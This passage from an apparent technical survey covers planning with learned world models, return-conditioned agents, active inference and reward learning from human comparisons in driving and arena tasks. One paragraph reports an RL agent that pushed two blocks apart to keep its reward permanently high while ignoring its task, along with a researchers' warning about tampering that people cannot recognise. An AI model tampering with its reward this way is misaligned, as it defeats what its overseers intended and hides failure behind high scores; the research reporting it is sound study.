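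Su and colleagues also found it difficult to set the strength. The best value of $\lambda$ was about 4 for DriveWAM and 0.05 for the other two models, and at 0.20 DriveLaW scored four points lower than it did with no cost. Adding another cost for straying from the centre of the lane often made the results worse, because it altered plans that were already fine. The benchmark doesn't let the car drive on and face the consequences of its plan. The researchers also acknowledge that this kind of cost can reduce violations but doesn't guarantee that none occur.

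A cost can also change the plan without changing what the model predicts will happen. In *Is Energy Guidance All You Need?*, Su, Diermeyer and Lienkamp (2026) used a model that generates a driving video and a plan together, and added a cost to make the car brake behind an imaginary slow vehicle. Across 35 clips, the plan ended an average of 1.3 metres from the braking target, compared with 13.6 metres without the cost. The video hardly changed and still showed the road as if the car hadn't braked, so it couldn't be used to check the new plan. The researchers suspect that the video and the plan share too few of the network's layers, but they had not yet tested a fix.

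Other researchers change the training instead. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) trains a planner on several scored trajectories for each scene, so that it no longer depends on the single trajectory a human took. The planner scored 95.14 out of 100 on an earlier, easier version of NAVSIM, the highest among the compared planners that used only the benchmark's own planning data. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) learns a cost from expert behaviour, collision risk and departures from the road, whereas inverse reinforcement learning usually infers a cost from expert behaviour alone. In both cases, someone has judged which trajectories are better before the planner is used, so a user who disagrees has to use another cost at test time or retrain the planner.

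## Attainable outcomes: predicting success and planning for it

Rhinehart and colleagues turned a model of expert driving into a planner by assuming that the car reaches its goal. Engineers can do this with any model of trajectories. They assume a good result and infer which actions probably came before it, rather than searching for actions that lead to it. This approach is attractive because it can mostly use the networks that already predict text and images.

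But some good results depend on luck. Suppose the car at the bend can't see whether anything is coming in the opposite lane. If the lane is clear, route C gets the car to the goal in 9 seconds. If not, the car meets a lorry. An attainable outcome is one that the agent can reliably bring about by its own choices. Arriving safely in 9 seconds is possible but not attainable, because the car can't clear the lane. In the recorded trips past this bend, every car that arrived in 9 seconds took route C and found the lane clear. A model trained on those trips will correctly infer that a car arriving in 9 seconds took route C, but that doesn't make route C a good choice.

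### Three ways to assume success

Control as inference treats planning as a problem in probability. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds a yes-or-no variable $\mathcal{O}_t$ to the transition model, where "yes" means that step $t$ was optimal:

$$p(\mathcal{O}_t=1|s_t,a_t)=\exp(r(s_t,a_t))$$

A probability can't exceed 1, so this needs rewards of zero or less. Subtracting the largest reward from all of them achieves that without changing the result. If every action is equally likely beforehand, then assuming that every step was optimal gives

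$$p(\tau|\mathcal{O}_{1:T})\propto\Big[p(s_1)\prod_t p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)\Big]\exp\Big(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

The bracketed term is the probability that the world produces the trajectory $\tau$ given the actions in it, and the exponential gives more weight to trajectories with higher rewards. In a deterministic world, where each action has only one possible result, the bracketed term is the same for every trajectory possible from the starting state. The most probable trajectory is then the one with the highest reward, as in ordinary planning.

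Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, condition on a number instead. They use a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, as follows:

1. They take a fixed set of recorded episodes and label each step with its return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end.
2. They train the network to predict each action from the recent returns-to-go, states and actions.
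3. At test time, the user sets the first return-to-go to a desired total, such as an expert's score.
4. The agent carries out the predicted action, subtracts the reward it receives from the target, and repeats.

On nine datasets of simulated running and hopping, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, on a scale where an expert scores 100. Imitating all of the same data averaged 46.4, and Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a standard method that estimates the value of each action, averaged 63.9. CQL averaged 77.6 in a later comparison on the same nine kinds of dataset, so the Decision Transformer's lead over value-based methods is doubtful. Chen and colleagues also tried imitating only the episodes with the highest returns, which often worked about as well as the Decision Transformer. In a game of chance, though, some of those episodes have high returns because of luck.

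That later comparison comes from Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*. Their system, Diffuser, is a diffusion model that generates all the states and actions of a plan together. It aims to sample from

$$\tilde p(\tau)\propto p(\tau)\,h(\tau)$$

This has the same form as the imitative planning objective, but $p(\tau)$ describes all the recorded behaviour, expert or not. The function $h$ can be Levine's exponential of the total reward, in which case a learned predictor of the return guides the plan during denoising. It can also encode a goal. Diffuser then fixes the first and last states and fills in the rest, much as an image model fills in a missing part of a picture.

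In maze tasks, Diffuser averaged 119.5 on a scale where the reference controller scores 100, compared with 47.0 for the best value-based method. When the goal moved between episodes, Diffuser scored 129.4 without retraining, while the value-based method fell to 16.9. On three block-stacking tasks, Diffuser averaged 54.4 out of 100, and the best alternative averaged 8.1.

Janner and colleagues define their planning problem with deterministic dynamics, $s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)$. In the mazes, Diffuser could follow a whole plan without checking its position along the way. In a more random environment, the steering could cause problems because it changes the predicted states as well as the actions. A plan could then score higher because it includes a lucky event.

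### A safe action and a gamble

An agent has to choose once between two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The gamble gives a reward of 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, so it yields 0.5 on average. The agent's learned model matches these probabilities exactly, so any bad choice comes from how the agent uses the model.

With return conditioning, the user asks for a return of 5. Only the gamble ever yields 5, so every matching episode in the data contains the gamble, and the agent always gambles. More data can't help, because the prediction is already correct.

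Control as inference uses all the outcomes and weights each one by the exponential of its reward. Starting from equal priors, the weights of the two actions are

$$w_{\text{safe}}=e^1\approx 2.72,\qquad w_{\text{gamble}}=0.1\,e^5+0.9\,e^0\approx 15.74$$

and the probability of gambling is $15.74/(15.74+2.72)\approx 0.85$. Winning accounts for 14.84 of the gamble's weight of 15.74. Once the calculation has assumed success, it therefore treats the gamble as though it wins 94% of the time instead of 10%. Levine describes this as assuming that the agent has some control over the dynamics, with a penalty for departing from the true odds.

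His correction is to hold the dynamics fixed, so that only the policy can change, and to maximise expected reward plus entropy. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. If $p$ is the probability of the safe action, the objective is

$$J(p)=p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot 0.5-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=0.5$, so

$$p=\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+e^{0.5}}\approx 0.62$$

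| Method | Probability of the safe action | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a return of 5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Weight outcomes by the exponential of reward | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Choose at random | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Fix the dynamics, maximise reward plus entropy | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Maximise expected reward | 1 | 1.00 |

Both methods that assume success do worse than choosing at random. The corrected method still gambles 38% of the time, but only because the entropy term rewards variety. Levine includes an optional temperature $\alpha$ that controls this effect by dividing the rewards. At $\alpha=0.5$, the corrected method chooses the safe action 73% of the time, and this rises toward 100% as $\alpha$ approaches zero. Lowering the temperature makes the uncorrected method worse, and at $\alpha=0.5$ it gambles 99.7% of the time. It chooses the safe action at most about 51% of the time, whatever the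 temperature.

In problems with many steps, the difference lies in how an agent values an action whose result is uncertain. If $V(s')$ is the value of the next state, the two rules are

$$Q_{\text{assumed}}=r+\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{V(s')}\big],\qquad Q_{\text{fixed}}=r+\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]$$

Under the first rule, one excellent result can outweigh many terrible ones, even if the excellent result is unlikely. The second rule takes an ordinary average. For the gamble, the first rule gives 2.76 and the second gives 0.5.

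Levine's correction assumes that the agent knows how likely each outcome is. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) considers an agent that still has to learn how its world works. It presents K-learning, an earlier algorithm, as a modification of control as inference that handles this uncertainty.

### Experiments in games of chance

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested return conditioning where luck matters. Their simplest test has one safe action, which always pays 1, and two gambles that lose money on average. Asking for a modest return doesn't solve the problem here, because one of the gambles also pays 1 half the time. With equal amounts of data on each action, a third of the episodes that paid 1 came from that gamble, whose average payoff is −2.5. An agent that copies those episodes in proportion earns

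$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1+\tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5)\approx-0.17$$

Paster and colleagues prove when an agent trained this way can reliably achieve the result it conditions on, assuming unlimited data and a perfect fit. It can do so if, and only if, assuming the result doesn't change the transition probabilities:

$$p(s_t|s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1})=p(s_t|s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1},\,I(\tau)=z)$$

$I(\tau)$ is whatever the agent conditions on, such as the return, and $z$ is the requested value. This is a precise test of whether an outcome is attainable. A return of 5 fails the test because conditioning on it raises the gamble's chance of winning from 10% to 100%.

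Their remedy, ESPER, replaces each episode's return with an average over similar episodes:

1. One network sorts the episodes into clusters. It learns to make the cluster labels useful for predicting the agent's actions but useless to a second network that tries to predict the next state.
2. Another network estimates the average return of each cluster.
3. The agent trains as a Decision Transformer does, but with these averages in place of the actual returns.

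In the two-action example, a perfect clustering would put the safe episodes in one group, with an average of 1, and all the gambles in another, with an average of 0.5. Asking for 1 would then select the safe action. No cluster would have an average of 5, so the user would have no reason to ask for it.

The researchers also used Connect Four and a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048. In Connect Four, the opponent had a 20% chance of failing to play in the rightmost column, and part of the data came from a player who always played there. The best possible average return on every task is 1.

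| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper reports in its text that the return-conditioned agent scored no more than 0.2 in Connect Four, but its table contradicts this. ESPER did best according to both, but whether the Decision Transformer beat CQL depends on which is correct. The gambling result is clearer, because CQL did well there, which suggests that the fault comes from conditioning on returns and not from learning from a fixed dataset. In 2048, increasing the data from 250,000 steps to 5 million didn't improve the return-conditioned agent.

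ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the dynamics, and its results can vary with the training settings and the clusters it finds. Paster and colleagues tested it only with returns as goals and note that an average may suit other goals less well. For instance, the average of several goal photographs may not show a state the agent could reach.

### Keeping luck out of the target

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) point out another weakness of conditioning on averages in *Dichotomy of Control*. Two very different behaviors can have the same average return, and a policy conditioned on that average may mix them. For example, if some drivers pass a fallen tree on the left and others on the right, a car steered halfway between them would hit the tree.

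Their method conditions on a learned code $z$ that describes how the rest of the episode goes. The code may contain information about later actions but not about luck. They express this with mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

$$\text{MI}(r_t;z\,|\,\text{history},s_t,a_t)=0,\qquad \text{MI}(s_{t+1};z\,|\,\text{history},s_t,a_t)=0$$

Once the history, state and action are known, the code must add no information about the reward or the next state. Earlier methods limited the total information in such a code, so a tight limit also removed useful information about the actions, and a loose one allowed the code to include information about chance outcomes.

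At test time, the agent samples many codes, estimates the average return for each, and follows the one with the highest estimate. Yang and colleagues prove that this estimate equals the agent's actual average return if the constraints hold exactly, the probabilities in the data match those in the environment, and training introduces no error. Real training only approximates these conditions.

One of Yang and colleagues' tests shows how data from a poor player can make return conditioning worse. Suppose one slot machine pays out 90% of the time and another 10%, but the recorded player chose the good machine in only 100 of 1,000 plays. Each machine then produces about 90 wins. An agent that conditions on winning therefore chooses each machine half the time and wins 50% of its plays, while always choosing the good machine would win 90%. Yang and colleagues' method came close to the best possible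 result at every setting they tried.

They also used FrozenLake, a game in which the agent often slips sideways on ice. When the recorded player took random actions 30% of the time, their method and the Decision Transformer did about equally well. At 50% their method was ahead, and at 70% the Decision Transformer was little better than plain imitation. On simulated robots with added noise, their method generally beat the Decision Transformer, but a simpler code without the constraints often matched it on the easier robots.

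*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) presents CART, which relabels recorded episodes before training a Decision Transformer to make it robust in games that involve both chance and an opponent. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes other systems that replace the return with a target computed by dynamic programming, or that add estimates of each action's value to the training loss. In the two-action example, an accurate value-based target would label every gamble 0.5, whether it won or lost.

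Return conditioning was attractive partly because it avoided estimating values, as Chen and colleagues wanted, but these remedies bring back some kind of average over chance. *DT-JEPA* (2026) lists systems that condition on demonstrations, future states or learned descriptions of the task, and concludes that this choice is central to how well they generalise. Conditioning on something other than the return isn't enough by itself, though, because a future state can also depend on luck.

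### When conditioning is harmless

In a deterministic world, a sequence of actions that worked once from a given state will work again. Chen and colleagues give the example of finding the shortest path through a graph, where each step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the goal. Their training data contained only random walks, but conditioning on the highest return produced the shortest paths, because only short walks get high returns.

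Paster and colleagues say that the simulated robots and Atari games usually used as tests are deterministic or nearly so, and that this hid the fault. The strong results of the Decision Transformer and Diffuser on such tasks therefore don't show how well either would perform when outcomes depend on chance.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports a 2022 proof by Brandfonbrener and colleagues that return conditioning finds the best policy only if the dynamics are nearly deterministic, the data cover expert behaviour, and each return points to a single best action. Rare events do no harm to this method if they hardly affect the return, but they can mislead it when their effect is large. In an example from Yang and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 10, while the other gives 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. The second action is nearly deterministic,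 since it gives nothing 99% of the time. Conditioning on a return of 100 still selects it, although its average reward is only 1, all of which comes from the rare event.

Whether a world counts as deterministic also depends on what the agent can see. The lorry's position is already fixed, but for a driver who can't see around the bend, a clear lane is a matter of chance. Paster and colleagues include driving and conversation among the tasks where hidden information makes outcomes look random. If a camera showed the whole road, the model could learn that 9-second arrivals happen only when the lane is clear.

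Even when luck plays no part, these methods may miss a good plan that no single recording contains. Suppose one driver went from A to B and another from B to C. A planner that works backwards from the goal can join the two trips, but according to the survey, sequence models cannot, because they predict forwards. Diffuser did join paths in a simple case, generating a V-shaped path after training only on straight ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method still struggles to join trips this way.

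### Active inference

Some researchers would say that separating predictions from preferences is a mistake. Active inference is a theory of perception and action from neuroscience. It grew out of the free energy principle, which describes living things as systems that keep their observations unsurprising according to their own model of the world. Variational free energy is an upper bound on that surprise, and an agent can lower this bound by improving its beliefs or by acting so that it observes what it expects.

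*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes preferences as a distribution over observations within the agent's own model, representing the states that an organism has to stay in to survive. For example, a healthy person's body temperature is nearly always close to 37°C, so a good model of that person gives such readings a high probability. A reading of 41°C is both surprising and dangerous.

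For choices about the future, the theory uses expected free energy. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, write it for a plan $\pi$, hidden states $x$ and observations $o$ approximately as

$$\mathcal{G}(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}_{Q(o|\pi)}\big[\ln\tilde p(o)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{Q(o|\pi)}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big[Q(x|o)\,\|\,Q(x|\pi)\big]\Big]$$

Here $Q$ contains the agent's predictions, and the preference distribution $\tilde p(o)$ gives a high probability to what the agent wants to observe. The first term is low when the agent expects to get what it prefers. The second term uses $D_{\text{KL}}$, which measures how much two distributions differ, to measure how much the agent expects to learn. An agent that minimises $\mathcal{G}$ therefore seeks both preferred outcomes and information.

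Advocates of active inference value having a single measure for both perception and choice. *From Artificial Intelligence to Active Inference* (2025) says that minimising free energy does "all the heavy lifting" in both. Active inference expresses beliefs and preferences as probabilities, so an agent can directly compare the benefit of looking around the bend with the benefit of arriving sooner. In other approaches to reinforcement learning, designers often add a separate bonus for exploring.

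Expected free energy also handles the gamble better than conditioning on success does. For agents that observe the state directly, *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (2025) gives it as the expected surprise under the preference distribution minus the entropy of the predicted states. Suppose the preference for each payoff is proportional to the exponential of its reward. The expected surprise is then lower for the safe action by 0.5, the difference between the average payoffs. The gamble's result has an entropy of about 0.33 and the safe action's has none, which reduces the safe action's advantage to about 0.17. An agent that chooses plans with probability proportional to $e^{-\mathcal{G}}$ takes the safe action 54% of the time.

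But halving the rewards before taking the exponential would reverse the order. The safe action's advantage would fall to 0.25, and the gamble would rank higher because its result is less predictable. "Addressing the Subsumption Thesis" interprets the entropy term as a tendency to keep future options open, but the uncertainty here comes only from chance, and gambling gives the agent no further choices. Measuring preferences and curiosity in the same units doesn't determine how strong one should be relative to the other.

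Millidge and colleagues question whether expected free energy follows from the theory. Proponents often present it as ordinary free energy extended into the future, but Millidge and colleagues derive an extension they consider more natural and find that it discourages exploration. Expected free energy equals that quantity minus the expected information gain, so the incentive to explore comes from the extra term, not from minimising future free energy. Their argument concerns discrete-time versions of the theory, and they say the conclusions may differ in continuous time.

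They propose starting instead from the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the future it desires. This keeps the drive to explore but requires two models, an accurate one and a deliberately biased one. The formula for expected free energy already contains two distributions, $Q(o|\pi)$ for what the agent predicts and $\tilde p(o)$ for what it prefers. Reversing the preferences would leave the predictions unchanged, just as reversing a reward would.

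Merging predictions and preferences would cause trouble, because evidence should correct a prediction but not necessarily a preference. Suppose an agent has always gambled, has received nothing 90% of the time, and takes its preferences from its own record. It would treat receiving nothing as its preference and keep gambling. Taking preferences from typical experience works better for body temperature, because animals that were typically at a dangerous temperature didn't survive. Most tasks that people give to machines have had no similar process to remove bad outcomes from the record.

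Recent work separates predictions from preferences. *Active Inference with People* (2026), which uses active inference to choose questions in experiments, writes the predictions as $q$ and the preferences as $p^*$, and notes that $\ln p^*$ can be read as a reward function. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) likewise describes the preference distribution as proportional to an exponentiated reward. In *JAXbounce* (2026), an agent plays a game similar to Pong. Its preference distribution is a bell curve centred on the signal for hitting the ball, and the designers chose the centre and width.

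*Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) says that researchers have largely overlooked how to specify the preference distribution and how that choice affects an agent, and it compares several versions in a small grid world. On standard reinforcement learning tasks, researchers commonly treat the reward signal as the observation an active inference agent prefers, so the preferences still come from whoever wrote the reward.

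## Preferred outcomes: human comparisons and adjustable trade-offs

Most people can tell good driving from bad more easily than they can write a cost function for it. A reward model is a function, learned from such human judgements, that predicts how much a person would favour a state, an action or a trajectory. A passenger who watches clips of routes A and B and prefers A gives the car some information about grass, without having to decide how many seconds of travel time a strip of verge is worth.

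People can only judge what they see. If a car has never left the road, its passenger has had no reason to object, and an ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns that leaving the road is bad by doing it. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma et al., 2022) trained such an agent in a simulated arena with no walls. Even in the best case, the agent fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. An agent with a world model can predict the fall and show the prediction to a person, who can object before the agent falls.

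Imagined scenes can also distinguish preferences that lead to the same choices in everyday situations. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, illustrate this with the trolley problem, in which a conductor can divert a train from one group of people towards another. If one track is empty, or if the train is already heading for the smaller group, a conductor who wants the fewest deaths and one who refuses to harm anybody deliberately will act the same way. They will act differently when the train is heading for the larger group and there is somebody on the other track. A model can construct this scene, which recordings of ordinary journeys will hardly ever contain.

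### From comparisons to rewards

The usual way to turn comparisons into rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on ranking by paired comparisons. Let $\hat R_0$ and $\hat R_1$ be the total rewards that the reward model $\hat r$ gives to two clips, each the sum of $\hat r(s_t,a_t)$ over the clip's steps. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

$$p=\frac{e^{\hat R_0}}{e^{\hat R_0}+e^{\hat R_1}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R_0-\hat R_1)}}$$

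The person's answer becomes a label $\mu$, which is normally 1 for the first clip, 0 for the second and 0.5 for a tie. Training minimises the cross-entropy between the labels and the predictions:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum\big[\mu\ln p+(1-\mu)\ln(1-p)\big]$$

For a single pair, the loss is lowest when $p=\mu$. Solving for the difference between the two rewards gives

$$\hat R_0-\hat R_1=\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

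| Label | Reward gap that minimises the loss |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | ln 3, about 1.10 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 |
| 0.98 | 3.89 |
| 1 | Unbounded |

With a label of 0.75, the loss is therefore lowest at a modest gap. The label has the same effect as showing the pair to 100 people and having 75 choose the first clip. With a label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, but in practice the gap stays finite because training stops and one network has to fit many pairs at once.

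Comparisons reveal only differences in total reward. If both clips have the same number of steps, adding a constant to the reward for every step changes neither the difference between them nor the predicted answer. A reward of −1 per second everywhere therefore fits any set of equal-length comparisons as well as a reward of +1 per second everywhere. But if the planner scores whole trips around the bend, it picks route B under the first reward and route A under the second. Engineers can avoid this by giving every candidate plan the same number of steps, so that the constant cancels out.

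### Asking about imagined behaviour

Reddy and colleagues called their method ReQueST, short for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization. It asks for labels instead of comparisons, and it works in a loop:

1. An agent explores by acting at random, and a world model learns from the recordings.
2. ReQueST searches for an imagined trajectory that would be useful to ask about.
3. The user labels each step of it as good, unsafe or neutral.
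4. Four classifiers learn to predict the labels.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the user is satisfied with what the reward model treats as good and bad. The agent then plans by MPC.

The search in step 2 maximises

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p_\phi(\tau)$$

where $p_\phi(\tau)$ is the probability of the trajectory according to the world model, so a larger $\lambda$ makes the query more realistic. $J$ measures how useful the query would be, and ReQueST uses four versions of it in turn.

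| What $J$ rewards | Purpose of the query |
|---|---|
| Disagreement among the four classifiers | To settle cases they can't yet label |
| High predicted reward | To catch bad behaviour that the model scores too highly |
| Low predicted reward | To collect examples of danger, which are otherwise rare |
| Distance from earlier queries | To cover more kinds of behaviour |

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal region on a flat map and avoid a trap. In the first labelled examples, states at the lower left were neutral and states further up and to the right were good. The reward model extrapolated that states even further up and right, past the goal, would be better still, so the queries with the highest predicted reward were in the top right corner. The user labelled these as neutral, which corrected the error before any agent had acted on it.

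The agent started training in the corner furthest from the trap, but in the test it started in the opposite corner and had to go around the trap. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. The comparison methods could query only trajectories the agent had actually followed, so they never learned about the trap, and their agents failed in 75% of tests. The setup favoured imagined queries because Reddy and colleagues wrote the motion model by hand, let each query jump to any point on the map, and chose the starting points so that the other methods would miss the trap. When the agent was tested from its training position, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes did worse.

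The driving game Car Racing was a fairer test because the starting conditions were the same in training and testing. ReQueST earned more reward than the other methods, even though the world model had to learn to predict the game's images. Queries about low-reward behaviour contributed most, because a car trying to drive well provides few examples of leaving the road. In this game, the queries had to follow the world model's predictions closely, since less constrained ones produced clips that people would have struggled to interpret. All the users in these experiments were programs that knew the true reward.

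The labels also don't specify how much each category matters. Reddy and colleagues chose those values. In Car Racing, they assigned 10 to a good step, −1 to an unsafe one and 0 to a neutral one, so one new patch of road makes up for ten steps on the grass. On the map with the trap, they used 1 for a good step and −10 for an unsafe one. The engineer therefore still decides how much progress would justify entering a state the user has labeled unsafe.

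### Apples at the edge of a cliff

Rahtz and colleagues tested ReQueST with real people in a three-dimensional arena seen from a first-person view. The agent had to eat three apples by moving close to them, and one apple was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version, the agent could fall off the edge of the arena.

Twenty contractors each explored the arena for eight hours while trying to stay safe. A world model trained on their recordings, about 15,000 in total, learned to predict the view. Contractors spent another 10 hours giving feedback through reward sketches. For each sketch, a contractor watched a clip generated by the world model and drew a curve between −1 and 1 that rose as the agent approached an apple and fell below zero near the edge. The first 500 sketches covered clips of random actions. The next 200 were split evenly between clips that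 the reward model scored highly and clips that it scored badly.

The agent planned with MPC, choosing among 128 random sequences of 100 steps and replanning after every 50.

| Agent | Apples eaten, out of 3 | Safety at the cliff edge |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 1 | Fell in about half of the episodes |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 3 | Fell more than 900 times during training |
| ReQueST with sketches | 2 | 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than ordinary reinforcement learning |

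Most of ReQueST's unsafe events were contractors falling while exploring. Removing the recordings of those falls and repeating the whole process didn't significantly change how safely the agent behaved, so the model didn't have to be trained on falls. The safe recordings contained plenty of positions near the edge, and the contractors gave those positions low rewards.

A preference can be clear to people and still mislead a planner. The sketches rewarded being near an apple, so the best plan was to walk up to one and stand beside it without eating it. Rahtz and colleagues therefore added a hand-written bonus of 100 points when an apple disappeared at close range. They also tried the simpler labels from the original ReQueST, but the agent trained on them barely managed to eat one apple, because only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed an apple being eaten.

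In a second version of the arena, the distance between two red blocks determined the ordinary agent's reward. The agent learned to push the blocks apart, which kept its reward permanently high, and mostly ignored the apples. The ReQueST agent got its reward from the sketches, in which touching a block was bad, and it was the only agent that could do the task. This protection depends on people recognising tampering. Rahtz and colleagues warn that a more capable system might tamper in ways that people can't recognise.

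They also point out that some dangers have no warning zone. If a robot is holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor, there are almost no intermediate states between a safe grip and a broken cup. A model could learn from dropped plastic cups instead, if its predictions carry over to porcelain.

### Comparisons with a reason attached

Generating good queries by search is slow. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) reports that ReQueST took over three minutes to compute each 50-step clip in Car Racing. The best ReQueST model needed 75 clips, so the user would have waited about four hours and spent another 102 minutes labelling. MoP-RL, a 2023 system, replaced the labels with comparisons but kept the repeated search.

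Kazantzidis and colleagues' own system, DROPJ, has a person drive inside the world model instead:

1. **Learn the world model.** The researchers recorded 600 episodes of Car Racing. An encoder compresses each image to 32 numbers, and a recurrent network predicts the next 32 from the present ones and the driver's action.
2. **Drive inside it.** A person uses the arrow keys to steer the imagined car while the model draws each predicted frame. They try out different manoeuvres and leave the road on purpose. Ten episodes take about five minutes.
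3. **Compare clips and give reasons.** The system cuts these episodes into 20-step clips and shows them in pairs. The person says whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which one they prefer.
4. **Learn the reward model.** Three networks fit the answers using the Bradley-Terry loss.
5. **Drive.** The car uses MPC, choosing among 15 sequences of actions, such as turning left for 10 steps and then going straight for 5, and replanning after every 4 steps.

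The reasons affect the labels in step 3:

| First clip | Second clip | Preference | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | Not asked | 1 |
| Unsafe | Safe | Not asked | 0 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Not asked | 0.5 |
| Safe | Safe | First | 0.75 |
| Safe | Safe | Second | 0.25 |
| Safe | Safe | Neither | 0.5 |

If a passenger prefers route A to the grass verge, the label is 1. If they prefer a brisk drive in the car's own lane to a slow one, the label is 0.75. Matching the first label exactly requires an unbounded gap between the two options, while matching the second requires a gap of 1.10. The verge and the opposite lane are both unsafe, so comparing them gives a label of 0.5, even if the passenger thinks the opposite lane is far worse.

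A person took about 66 minutes to answer 500 comparisons and give reasons. Without reasons, the comparisons took 59 minutes, or 62 if the person could also choose a tie, so giving reasons added little work. These times exclude recording the 600 original episodes and training the world model, which took about 10 hours on one graphics processor.

Kazantzidis and colleagues then compared the best version of each method over ten drives. The table compares DROPJ with three alternatives that used clips from the same kind of imagined driving.

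| Alternative | DROPJ's return | DROPJ's time on grass |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with ties, no reasons | Lower (p = 0.0058) | Lower (p = 0.0215) |
| Comparisons without ties or reasons | No significant difference (p = 0.16) | Lower (p = 0.0036) |
| Good, unsafe and neutral labels | Higher (p = 0.0002) | Lower (p = 0.0149) |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the methods were equal. DROPJ's car slowed down for turns, whereas the others often kept their speed and touched the grass or spun. The return counts new patches of road, so this caution explains why DROPJ's return was lower than that of comparisons with ties. The evidence that a human driver produces better clips than ReQueST's search is weaker. With the same kind of labels, the return was higher with the human driver (p = 0.06), and there was no difference on grass.

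Ten drives by one selected model don't show how much the results would vary with retraining. Training on a second person's answers is a useful check, and the resulting car stayed off the grass completely and earned about the same return as the first car.

### Where the safety reasons fail

The DROPJ paper describes the agent's training as completely safe because the agent learns from imagined driving. But the world model learns from recordings, and these had to include unsafe driving, because a model that has only seen cars on the road may not be able to show a believable car on the grass. In the experiment, the researchers made such recordings by driving off the road in the game. For real machines, they suggest using past failures or controlled accidents, such as a vehicle stopping gently against a foam barrier. The apple experiment could do without examples of falls because the contractors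 gave low marks to approaching the edge, whereas in DROPJ people judge driving on the grass itself.

Wrong answers do the most damage when they concern pairs with an unsafe clip. When the researchers deliberately corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe, DROPJ lost some return but stayed almost entirely off the grass. When they corrupted answers about pairs with an unsafe clip, it tolerated error rates up to 10% to some extent and broke down above 15%.

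Careful people probably make fewer mistakes than that. Two people were shown the same 600 pairs. Among the pairs both answered, they disagreed on 6 of the 293 related to safety (about 2%) and 22 of the 97 others (about 23%). But both skipped 172 pairs, some because the clips were ambiguous and some because the world model had generated something impossible. A labeller who had to answer every question would probably make more mistakes.

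The researchers suspect that the reward model also learned to favour staying on grey and avoiding green, rather than staying on the road. The car still drove well when they changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but much worse when they changed both. The people who gave the answers were thinking about roads, but the road was grey in every clip they saw, so their answers fit a preference for grey just as well.

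Kazantzidis and colleagues state as a theorem that reward models learned with safety reasons "prioritise safe behaviour over other performance objectives". The proof concerns how strongly each answer affects training. The slope of the loss with respect to the reward gap is $p-\mu$, where $p$ is the model's predicted preference probability and $\mu$ is the label. When the model is undecided, $p$ is 0.5, so the slope has a magnitude of 0.5 for a safety answer with a label of 1 and 0.25 for an ordinary answer with a label of 0.75.

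This explains why safety answers have more influence, but it doesn't guarantee how the car will drive. Three ordinary answers in favour of cutting close to the kerb can together outweigh one safety answer against it. Faster driving can also outweigh staying on the road, because the reward gap between road and grass is finite. If training stops when the reward model assigns a 95% probability to a person choosing the road over the grass, the gap is 2.94. If each stretch of faster driving is worth 1.10, a plan with three such stretches gains 3.30, and the planner will choose it even if it crosses the grass.

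The harder tests also provide evidence against a general rule for weighting answers. Kazantzidis and colleagues added potholes and other cars to the game, and let the person name the most serious danger in each pair of clips. Each danger had its own label weight. With potholes only, weighting ordinary answers at 0.75 and both dangers at 1 led to safer driving than weighting everything at 1. With other cars as well, the same change reduced collisions, but the car drove on grass and hit potholes more often. This may be partly because some ordinary answers had favoured clips in which the car kept its distance from obstacles, so reducing their weight also made the driving less cautious.

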